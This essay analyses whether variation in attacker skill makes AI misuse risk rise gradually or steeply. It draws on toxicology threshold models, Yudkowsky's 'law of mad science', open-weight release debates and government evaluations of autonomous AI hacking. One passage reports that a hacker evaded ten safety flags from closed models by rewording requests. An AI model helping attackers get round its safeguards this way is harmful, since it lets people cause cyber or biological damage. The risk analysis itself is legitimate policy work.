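# Does variation in attacker skill make AI misuse risk rise gradually?

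## How individual thresholds add up to total risk

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) defined it loosely as any practice that aims to undermine the security of a person, a group or a society. They expected progress in AI to increase the number of people who can carry out a given attack, the rate of attacks and the range of targets. Whether the number of capable attackers grows gradually as AI models improve, or stays near zero and then rises sharply, depends as much on the people as on the models.

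A would-be attacker is a person or group that wants to cause a given harm, whether or not it is able to. Skill is shorthand for the expertise, resources and persistence that make an attacker able to cause the harm. An attacker can have one of these without the others (a rich group may have no competent virologist, and a competent hacker may give up quickly), but a single term is enough for most purposes. Uplift is how much an AI model increases an attacker's chance of success. Some writers measure uplift in damage instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines it as the difference in expected harm with and without the AI, and represents attackers by a distribution of the time they invest in an attempt.

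### Why the shape of the rise matters

The question matters most for open-weight AI models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that sells access to a closed model through its own servers can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or cut off a customer. It can do none of this once other people have the weights on their own computers, and they can remove the safeguards with further training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back.

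Many people who disagree about open release agree that it is acceptable up to some level of capability and too dangerous beyond it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It also wrote that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (release the weights), a yellow zone (restrict or stage access) and a red zone (suspend the release).

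The 2025 blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* sets an unusually high threshold for withholding models. It estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The author still thinks the benefits of releasing them probably outweigh that harm, mainly because outside safety researchers could use them to reduce the larger danger of AI escaping human control. The author expects the harm to outweigh the benefits for models that significantly speed up AI research itself.

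A line of this kind is easiest to defend if risk jumps somewhere near it. Such a jump would show up in the aggregate curve, which plots total misuse risk against AI capability. Capability has no natural unit, so it is sensible to measure it in capability increments, where one increment is the improvement from one generally available model to the next. A rise in risk is gradual if it spreads over many increments and steep if most of it falls within one or two.

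If risk rises steeply, months without serious incidents are weak evidence that the next release will be safe, and a developer that releases one model too many cannot take the weights back. If risk rises gradually, early incidents give some warning, but no single release is clearly the one to stop, so deciding where to stop means choosing how much harm to tolerate.

Claude Mythos is a model so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Lambert had written that an accidental release of its weights would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk". By late October 2026, after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, Lambert largely stood by this gradual view but admitted to being nervous about it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

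### Ten attackers and one task

Suppose a harmful task has difficulty $d$. A would-be attacker with skill $s$, using an AI model that supplies help $c$, succeeds when

$$s + c \ge d.$$

The required skill is the least skill an attacker needs to do the harm with the AI available at the time. Here it is $d - c$, so each point of help from the AI lowers it by one point. Each attacker also has a personal threshold, the lowest level of AI capability at which that attacker can succeed, which here is $d - s$. The number of able attackers is the number of would-be attackers whose skill is at least $d - c$.

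Suppose two groups of ten people each face a task of difficulty 12. In the mixed group, skills run from 1 to 10, with one person at each level. In the uniform group, everyone has skill 5.

| AI help | Required skill | Able in the mixed group | Able in the uniform group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
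| 11 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In the mixed group, each point of help from 2 to 11 makes one more attacker able. In the uniform group, no one is able until help reaches 7, when all ten become able at once. In both groups, each attacker goes from unable to able at a single threshold, and average skill is nearly the same (5.5 against 5). The groups differ in spread, the standard deviation of attackers' skill, which is about 2.9 points in the mixed group and zero in the uniform one. A jump in each person's ability therefore doesn't imply a jump in the total.

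Mixed skills don't guarantee a gradual rise either, because the rise also depends on how much help each new AI model adds. If help starts at 1 and each model adds three points, the number of attackers enabled in the mixed group goes from 0 to 3, 6, 9 and finally 10 over four releases. A single release that raised help from 1 to 11 would enable all ten at once.

This crude arithmetic assumes that AI helps every attacker by the same amount, but it might help weak attackers more than strong ones. Such levelling would shrink the spread of effective ability, $s + c$, and a mixed group would start to behave like the uniform one. The arithmetic also assumes a fixed population of attackers, but Brundage and colleagues thought that the anonymity and psychological distance AI gives an attacker could make more people willing to attack.

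Attackers also share tools, so one group's work can lower many other people's thresholds. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open weights into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and a single release reaches all four tiers. They point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to run.

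### Lethal doses

The reasoning is much older than AI. When toxicologists gave batches of insects increasing doses of a poison and plotted the share killed against the dose, they usually got an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest around the point where half the insects die. They disagreed about what the curve meant. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, took it to describe mainly how individuals differ. In his view, each animal has its own lethal dose, the smallest that will kill it, and a given dose kills every animal whose lethal dose is no larger. The curve is therefore a running count of lethal doses from the most susceptible animal to the hardiest, and it is smooth even though each animal either lives or dies.

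Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, the textbook that set out the statistical method built on this idea, used the word tolerance for the individual's threshold. If $f(\lambda)$ is the distribution of tolerances in a population, the share that responds to a dose $\lambda_0$ is

$$P = \int_0^{\lambda_0} f(\lambda)\, d\lambda.$$

Read $\lambda_0$ as the AI help on offer and $f$ as the distribution of personal thresholds, and $P$ is the share of would-be attackers who are able. (An attacker who needs no AI at all has a threshold of zero or less and belongs in the count from the start.)

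Bliss worked backwards from death rates to how much animals vary in tolerance. Suppose a fumigant kills 38 of 40 beetles at one concentration and 20 of 40 at a lower one. If tolerances follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the lower concentration is at the middle of that distribution and the higher one is 1.645 standard deviations above it, so the gap between the two concentrations measures how much the beetles' tolerances vary. Nobody can expose matched batches of attackers to successive AI models and count the successes, so evidence about how much attackers vary has to come from less direct sources.

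A complication from toxicology also applies to AI misuse. Bliss found that toxicity data usually fitted the normal distribution only when the dose was on a logarithmic scale. How steep a curve looks depends on the units on its horizontal axis, which is a good reason to measure AI capability in releases instead of benchmark points.

Finney warned that insects in the same batch do not always respond independently. If temperature affects susceptibility and varies between batches, the insects in each batch will tend to live or die together. In the extreme case, all or none of the insects in a batch respond. A widely shared attack tool could similarly cause many would-be attackers to succeed or fail together. Finney also noted that an individual's tolerance varies from occasion to occasion, as an attacker's luck presumably does. This variation blurs each threshold a little and smooths the total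 further.

### Three meanings of total risk

So far the total has been the number of able attackers. Most people who worry about misuse care more about expected harm, the average damage per year across everything that might happen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates expected annual economic damage from estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

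Murray and colleagues distinguish uplift in efficacy (a better chance of success), in volume (more attacks) and in targets (richer or better-defended victims). In their results, all four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and no single factor was key. The estimates are tentative, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the decomposition shows that harm can keep rising after the number of attackers stops growing, because the same people can attack more often or pick bigger targets.

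Harm can also rise faster than the number of able attackers. Suppose each able attacker in the mixed group does yearly damage equal to his or her skill. At four points of help, only three of the ten are able, but their skills are 10, 9 and 8, so they already do 27 of the 55 units of damage that all ten would do. For a related reason, Murray and colleagues object to the common practice among AI developers of tying safeguards to capability thresholds. They argue that a capability score is a poor measure of risk because it leaves out who the attackers are, whom they attack and how the harm comes about.

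The remaining quantity is the chance of at least one catastrophe, which matters most when a single success would be a disaster for everyone. The blog post's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year shows that expected harm can be large even when this chance is small. Nearly all of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which by the author's figure killed around 30 million people. The toll would be far below the average in most years and enormous in a rare one. The author says the estimate depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent. The chance of a catastrophe need not rise in proportion to the number of attackers, since the first few able ones may account for most of it.

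The number of capable attackers can therefore rise gradually without the chance of a catastrophe also rising gradually.

### Gradual, slow and small

The horizontal axis of the aggregate curve is capability, not time. The mixed group's curve would be equally gradual whether ten points of help arrived over ten years or ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, found that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. An attacker who needs a capability that only closed models have today may soon be able to get it from an open-weight model.

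The curve's shape also doesn't determine its height. If the mixed group had ten thousand people instead of ten, the rise would be just as gradual, but each point of help would add a thousand able attackers instead of one.

A gradual rise can be harder to stop than a sudden one, because developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI developer Thinking Machines describes applying a version of this test to its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained variants to comply with harmful requests, found them comparable to open models already in circulation, and concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier.

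That reasoning is sound for one release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows any model that adds no more than one able attacker to the mixed group. If help rises one point at a time, ten releases in a row will pass, and by the end all ten people will be able attackers. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound even when each looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the accumulated rise in capability has shifted the threshold for release.

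## The case that differences in skill make risk rise gradually

The argument for a gradual rise assumes that would-be attackers differ widely in skill and that better AI lowers the required skill a little at a time. If so, each new model enables only the people who were already almost skilled enough. The argument also assumes that minor harms take less skill than catastrophic ones. This is a reason for some optimism, because minor harms should then come first and give warning.

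Brundage and colleagues made part of this argument in 2018. They expected more attackers mostly because AI lowers the cost of attacks by doing work that otherwise takes human labour, intelligence and expertise. They called this the expansion of existing threats and distinguished it from the introduction of new threats, meaning attacks that people could not practically carry out without AI. The argument that risk rises gradually is much stronger for expansion. Police can watch an existing population of fraudsters grow if phishing gets cheaper, but they have no such population to watch if a model makes a wholly new kind of attack possible.

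### How well the premises hold up

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes how AI could make less and less skilled people able to release a plague. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and was a co-author of the 2018 report. He thinks the sort of person who can do this without AI is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a PhD. He believes models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree in another subject through the whole process. He fears that an AI will next walk a person of average ability through each step and help when something goes wrong. Each of these groups is far larger than the one before it.

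Attackers also differ in how much money they have. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Nathan Lambert estimated that running an open-weight model of that size would take about a hundred high-end AI chips and cost roughly $10,000 a day. He published the estimate in his AI newsletter, Interconnects, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Far fewer people could afford that than could download the file. Lambert therefore thinks such a model would strengthen the best attackers first, and would not give a weapon of mass destruction to every teenager with an internet connection.

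The premise that required skill falls a little at a time is less certain. Amodei describes "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's general abilities, but progress on a particular skill can be much less even. *ExploitBench* tests how well models attack hardened software. On this test GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, scored 32.2%, and the closed Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Nobody knows how to convert these scores into required skill, so a doubled score might mean a large or small fall in what an attacker needs to know. Still, results like this are a reason to doubt that every release is a small step.

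One possible explanation is that an attack has many stages, and a model that improves sharply at one stage leaves the others to the attacker. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a case from the first half of 2026 that fits this fairly well. Investigators at OALABS Research obtained the working files of a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models. The hacker's instructions were vague and unskilled, and the AI supplied much of the missing expertise. Uren concluded that ordinary hacking no longer required a frontier model. However, open-weight models could not yet run whole campaigns unaided and mainly made experts faster.

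So an unskilled person had become able to cause an easier harm but not a harder one, as the gradual argument predicts. The case fits less well with the idea that people who almost have the required skill become able to cause harm first, because this hacker seems to have started far short of it.

### Where the warning comes from

The last premise, that small harms come first, needs closer examination than it usually gets. In the example of the two groups of ten people, suppose a minor harm has difficulty 12 and a major one has difficulty 16. In the mixed group, the most skilled person can do the minor harm once AI help reaches 2 and the major harm once it reaches 6. As help rises from 2 to 5, the number of people able to do the minor harm rises from one to four, while nobody can do the major one. Anyone counting minor incidents would have some warning of the major harm.

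But the minor harm gives just as much warning of the major harm in the uniform group. All ten people can do the minor harm once help reaches 7 and the major harm once it reaches 11. The warning is four points in both groups because it depends only on the gap in difficulty between the two harms, not on differences in skill.

Differences in skill produce a delay between the first person who can cause a given harm and the rest. For ransomware (malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays), the delay is useful because companies and police can learn from the first few cases. For an engineered pandemic, it helps very little because the first case is the disaster. The only useful warning would have to come from easier harms of a similar kind, since a rise in phishing is little guide to the risk from engineered viruses.

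The warning also has to arrive in time. Amodei thinks a biological attack probably won't happen the instant it becomes widely possible, because people with the ability may not act on it for a while. This delay is good in the short run, but it makes a period without attacks harder to interpret. The skill required can keep falling during that time, so by the first attack, many more people may be able to carry one out than when attacks first became possible.

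### Yudkowsky's law

The best-known version of the falling line is a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In Yudkowsky's version, which Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* calls Moore's Law for Mad Science, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

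Taken literally, the law makes a neat worked example. IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the share of people at or above a required IQ of $q$ is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{q - 100}{15}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The table shows what happens when the line drops by one point from three different places.

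| Required IQ | Able people per million | After a one-point drop | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 32 | 42 | 32% |
| 130 | 22,750 | 26,600 | 17% |
| 100 | 500,000 | 526,600 | 5% |

Each point adds the most people near the average, about 27,000 per million, although the percentage increase is largest when hardly anyone is able. Even the largest addition is less than 3% of the population, so the rise is gradual, spread over dozens of points.

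The rise is still large. If the line falls one point every 18 months, it takes 45 years to fall from 160 to 130, and the number of able people grows about 700-fold in that time. Near the start, that number doubles roughly every four years. Someone who looked only at the early part of this curve would see very fast growth from a tiny base and might reasonably call it an explosion.

The example is smooth partly because Yudkowsky's law fixes the size of the steps. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, restates the law as a drop of $x$ points every $y$ years and asks whether $x$ and $y$ stay constant. Its author, who calls the law vague, thinks constant values are about as plausible as P = NP, a mathematical statement that most computer scientists believe is false, and guesses that economic growth mostly sets the pace. If the steps can vary, the rise in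 risk can be abrupt. A single AI model that lowered the required IQ from 160 to 145 would multiply the number of people who meet the requirement by about 43, although only about one person in 740 would then meet it.

IQ is also a poor stand-in for skill. When the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) put the law on his blog, a reader called Anura replied that resourcefulness mattered more. Anura expected to find enough information online to design a nuclear bomb but not to be able to get the materials. Another reader, Nick P, pointed to the market for malicious software, where specialists sell ready-made parts. Someone who can buy the parts or hire the experts needs money and contacts more than intelligence. Both objections are right, but they don't affect the reasoning much, because money and contacts also vary between people, probably more than IQ does. As the requirement fell, the number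 of people who met it would still rise gradually.

### Gradual but alarming

Anura also came closer than most to stating the gradual argument outright. The number of people able to end most life on Earth can only grow, Anura wrote, and at some point it will be large enough that someone is likely to do it. A smooth increase in that number is enough for this prediction to hold if each able person has even a tiny chance of acting.

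Amodei reasons in much the same way. He expects AI, in the absence of countermeasures, to "continuously lower the barrier" to destruction on a larger and larger scale. By Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models may already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Added up over millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions. (He has a further worry, that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive.)

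People who agree that the barrier falls continuously can still disagree completely about how worried to be. Anura and Amodei are thinking about harms that would be disastrous even if they happened only once. The more relaxed version of the gradual view makes most sense for harms that happen often and that a society can survive, and its main defender has been writing about hacking.

### Lambert's forecast and second thoughts

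Lambert had doubts about the alarm over open-weight models from the start, noting in the April article that similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. Lambert took this one more seriously because digital infrastructure is so clearly vulnerable, and accepted that releasing weights might be morally grey above some level of hacking ability. Lambert also named two large unknowns: how much special expertise had gone into training Mythos, and how much of the world's important software defenders could repair in a few months of private access.

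The forecast came on 6 October 2026. By then GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to have reached Mythos's level of hacking ability, had been available for download for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert inferred that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine". Security incidents would clearly have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. Lambert also argued that the people raising the alarm had in effect predicted that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure, and that this prediction was falsifiable and on course to be wrong. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

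The wave of serious software flaws came later that month, and Lambert reviewed the forecast on 30 October. Lambert largely defended it and complained about exaggeration on the other side, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. But Lambert gave more credit than before to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a new era of instability. Lambert now expected a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. Lambert, who is not a cybersecurity expert, saw only a small gap between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down, and was nervous about which would happen.

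This review gives two main reasons to expect risk to rise gradually. First, an attack takes several steps. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have had to set a trap and get people to walk into it. Second, people fix things. Lambert thinks humans are good at muddling through and patching immediate problems.

Neither reason depends on differences between attackers. If every hacker were equally skilled, attacks would still take several steps and companies would still release patches. Lambert therefore reaches the same conclusion as the gradual argument without relying on its central premise, and an accurate forecast would do little to confirm that premise. The April point about the cost of chips does rely on the premise, but that barrier may not last. Uren thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone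 has a Mythos-level model running on a desktop computer.

September is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened in April. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected defenders, who by its account found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that this gave defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable. They work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the success of its policy, but the point is hard to dismiss, because defenders had months to prepare before GLM-5.3 arrived and would not have had that time if Mythos had been released with open weights in April.

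The lack of major damage so far is ambiguous in another way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, agreed at the end of October that there had been none (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #192*). He attributed this to security testers and well-meaning hackers being behind most of the important hacks, and thought the world was living on "borrowed time". If risk rises gradually, serious flaws should come to light before criminals make much use of them, which gives early warning, but one would also see this shortly before a steep rise.

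### What a gradual rise would mean for open release

If risk rises gradually, there is no natural point at which to stop releasing weights, so a government that sets a limit has to defend in public the amount of harm it tolerates. But a gradual rise also gives developers and governments time to learn. Thinking Machines proposes to use that time by releasing models in stages, each time choosing the most open option the evidence supports. Its test covers both the model and the conditions it is released into, including whether defenders are ready. Amodei favours a similar order for legislation, with transparency rules first and stricter, more targeted rules as evidence of particular dangers comes in. He thinks it may soon be time for targeted rules on biological weapons.

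Closed models give defenders some of the notice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In a long simulated hacking operation, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse than a weaker closed model seven months older. If gaps like these persist, defenders can test the best closed models to find out what open-weight models will soon be able to do. In an April article, Lambert put the delay at 6 to 18 months and called it a blessing.

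The main objection is that a warning may come after the release it should have prevented, and nobody can withdraw the weights. Suppose each release lowers the required IQ in Yudkowsky's example by one point, starting from 160, and the harm done with the first model comes to light only after three more are out. The required IQ is then 156, and about three times as many people meet it as at the start. Stopping releases at that point would prevent further growth in that number but would not reduce it.

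Some developers now launch a model before publishing its weights, so they could still decide against publishing them. In a discussion with Lambert (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Florian Brand put the gap at about two weeks for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is very little time for problems to appear. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert still saw little sign of trouble, and the wave of serious flaws came even later.

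Defenders of open release can reply that closed models are harder to police than the objection assumes. The hacker in Uren's case used two closed models in more than 1,000 sessions, and the models flagged a total of ten violations. The hacker got around all ten by rewording the requests. This weakens the objection only somewhat, because a company that eventually discovers such a customer can still close the account.

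The objection matters less if the world can adapt after a release. A patched software flaw stays patched, so better defences can make a model less dangerous even if it can't be recalled. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with AI-assisted hacking. He is much less hopeful about biology, where a disease spreads by itself while detection and vaccination take time to organise. The argument that risk rises gradually is therefore a fairly good reason to keep releasing open-weight models that are better at hacking, provided that each step is small and someone is monitoring the effects. It is a much weaker reason to release models that help with biological weapons, because a warning is less likely to come in time and would be harder to act on.

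## The case that risk could rise steeply anyway

A wide spread of skill in the population makes the number of able attackers rise gradually only if would-be attackers also differ in skill among themselves, and those differences still matter once they have AI to help them. Either condition could fail. Would-be attackers could be bunched near the bottom of the skill range, where one good model might enable most of them. Or AI could do so much of the work that the user's skill stops mattering.

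### Motive without ability

In a 2000 essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require neither rare materials nor large facilities. Amodei finds the essay too pessimistic, but he takes from it the idea that large-scale destruction requires both a motive and an ability. As long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, lone killers can do only limited damage.

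Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A biologist who could release a plague probably has a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to. People who want to kill at random are more often disturbed loners without the discipline to learn how. An AI that gave these loners the ability of a PhD virologist would break this correlation.

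If skill and motive were unrelated, experts and near-experts would be as common among would-be attackers as in the general population. A negative correlation makes them rarer among attackers. Models that help only skilled people then enable almost nobody, and most of the rise in risk comes when models start to help unskilled people.

Amodei's argument leads to a steep rise in this later part only if AI makes nearly all unskilled people capable of an attack at about the same time. He comes close to assuming this when he imagines a genius in everyone's pocket "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist". But unskilled people also differ from each other, and he expects the barrier to fall continuously.

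Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is some evidence against the correlation. Amodei replies that we would see this anyway, because only people with great ability succeed at attacks that require it, whatever the other would-be attackers are like. This reply is sound for difficult attacks but weaker for attacks that took little skill, because nothing filtered out the less educated in those cases.

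Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen raised, is that bad actors may never use a model that could help them. A biological attack might well infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people. It also doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. Even with an AI giving instructions, an attack could take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

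Differences in patience could make the curve more gradual, because AI probably replaces persistence less easily than expertise. Two people who know equally little virology may differ a lot in how long they would keep trying, and a model that shortened the work would enable the more patient person first. The rest of the objection is about how many people want to carry out such an attack at all, which lowers the curve without making it more gradual.

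Amodei considers all this "very flimsy protection". A loner's motives can change for no reason, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will spend the time needed. Also, only one person needs to have the motive. This is a strong argument if risk means the chance of a catastrophe, but a weaker one for a steep rise in the number of capable attackers. Terrorists who can plan for years are also the most likely to have gained some expertise, so they would become capable before the loners did.

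In a footnote, Amodei describes another way risk could jump. The methods of mass murderers seem to spread like fads. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology caused the change. If biological attacks became a fad, the number of would-be attackers could rise sharply between one AI model and the next, and risk would rise with it for a reason that has little to do with skill.

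### Three hundred novices and a fifth of an expert

A rough calculation shows how few experts there might be among would-be attackers. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. The United States, with 300 million inhabitants, would then have 300 such people. If 200,000 of its inhabitants have PhDs in biology, and they are as likely as anyone else to have the motive, the expected number of would-be attackers among them is 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and the rate of intent in particular is a guess.

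The argument for a gradual rise relies on experts becoming able to attack first, but when the expected number of experts with the motive is 0.2, there is about an 82% chance that none exists. If Amodei is right about the correlation, the expected number is even lower. It would be 0.02 if biologists were ten times less likely than other people to have the motive.

One reply is that the calculation leaves out everyone between the expert and the novice. By the time a model can guide someone with no biology training through a long laboratory procedure, it will long have been helping people with some training get past the steps where they were stuck. Suppose, again only for illustration, that five million Americans have partial training. They would include five would-be attackers. As the required skill fell, the number of able attackers would rise from 0.2 to about 5 and then to 300.

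This smooths the start of the curve but changes little else, since about 98% of the would-be attackers are still in the last group. How steeply the number rises from 5 to 300 depends on how much those untrained people differ from each other and on how much more capable each model is than the one before.

The reply is more useful as advice about where to look for warning. If there are five or fewer capable attackers, there may be no attacks to count, so the warning would have to come from studies that measure how much a model helps people with different amounts of training. These studies would detect help for experts before help for novices. A government that waited for proof that novices could succeed would therefore miss the period in which half-trained people were becoming dangerous.

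History also shows that some experts have had the motive to attack. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Experts like these are likely to do more damage per attempt than a novice would. But two cases are far too few to show that would-be attackers are spread smoothly over the skill range. Even if the expected number of expert attackers in the US were only 0.2, there would be an 18% chance of at least one, so a single American case isn't very surprising.

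Aum fits the calculation less well because it was an organisation, and the calculation counts individuals who each have both the motive and the training. A group needs only a few experts among its willing members, and it can pay for their equipment. Even so, Amodei notes that Aum's Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. Groups vary a great deal in money and staff, so for harms that organisations attempt, there are probably more attackers near the top of the skill range than a count of lone biologists suggests.

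### Ability without skill

Risk could also rise steeply however much attackers vary in skill. In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history and that computers have separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but whatever they could do came from their skill. Hackers derided as "script kiddies", however, understood little about computers and ran tools that other people had written. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is widening the gap much faster, because models can now carry out attacks with very little direction.

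In the example of the ten attackers, skill and AI help added up, and an attacker succeeded when $s + c \ge d$. If skill and ability come apart completely, the rule becomes

$$\max(s, c) \ge d.$$

If either the person or the model must be good enough alone, nobody in the mixed group, whose skills run from 1 to 10, can do a task of difficulty 12 until the model's help reaches 12. Then all ten can. Their skills still vary, but the variation has no effect because everyone depends on the same tool.

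Like Amodei, Schneier worries about who these people would be. He argues that any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because their long training also teaches a moral code. Winter, a reader of Schneier's blog, suggested instead that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous. Either way, AI would give the ability to people who had been through neither the training nor the selection.

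Schneier concedes that skilled attackers get better results from all the models, so the truth is somewhere between the two rules. Script kiddies are also a doubtful precedent for a sudden jump, since by his account their numbers grew over decades as the tools improved.

Another reader, posting as "anon", thought that even a vast increase in script kiddies wouldn't matter, because defences that stop one of them will stop them all. But anon added that if one can get in, they may all be able to. Risk would rise steeply if that happened.

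### A break-in with nobody at the keyboard

AISI has been measuring how close models are to being able to carry out attacks on their own. Its test range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and gets no human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for the two later models in the table. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is approximate and comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In that evaluation, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that performed as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on this range, stalled at step 11.

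| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 in 10 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With so few runs, the difference between two and three successes means very little, but the change from none to six is hard to explain by chance. Half of that change came between two versions of the same model, so large increases can happen without a new release.

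The average number of steps rose fairly evenly, by about five and then by six, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to more than half. Long chains of steps tend to show this pattern. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a series of phases that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each phase. If a model has the same chance $p$ of passing each of 32 steps, and stops at its first failure, its chance of finishing is $p^{32}$.

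| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

The formula fits only roughly, because real steps are not equally hard and models get stuck at particular ones. But it shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain in finished attacks.

A skilled hacker can take over where the model stops, so a model that completes 16 steps leaves less to do than one that completes 11. As the remainder shrinks, less skilled people can take over too, which fits the argument that risk rises gradually. But people who rely wholly on the model can't take over at all, so a model that stops after 22 steps is hardly more useful to them than one that stops after 11. They all have the same threshold, which is the point at which the model can finish. The same progress in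 AI can therefore enable skilled people gradually and unskilled people nearly all at once.

Nor does the model have to be very reliable. If it finishes three times in ten, an operator who can make three independent attempts has about a 66% chance of at least one success. (A real company might notice the first failure and make the next attempt harder.)

### Zero Energy

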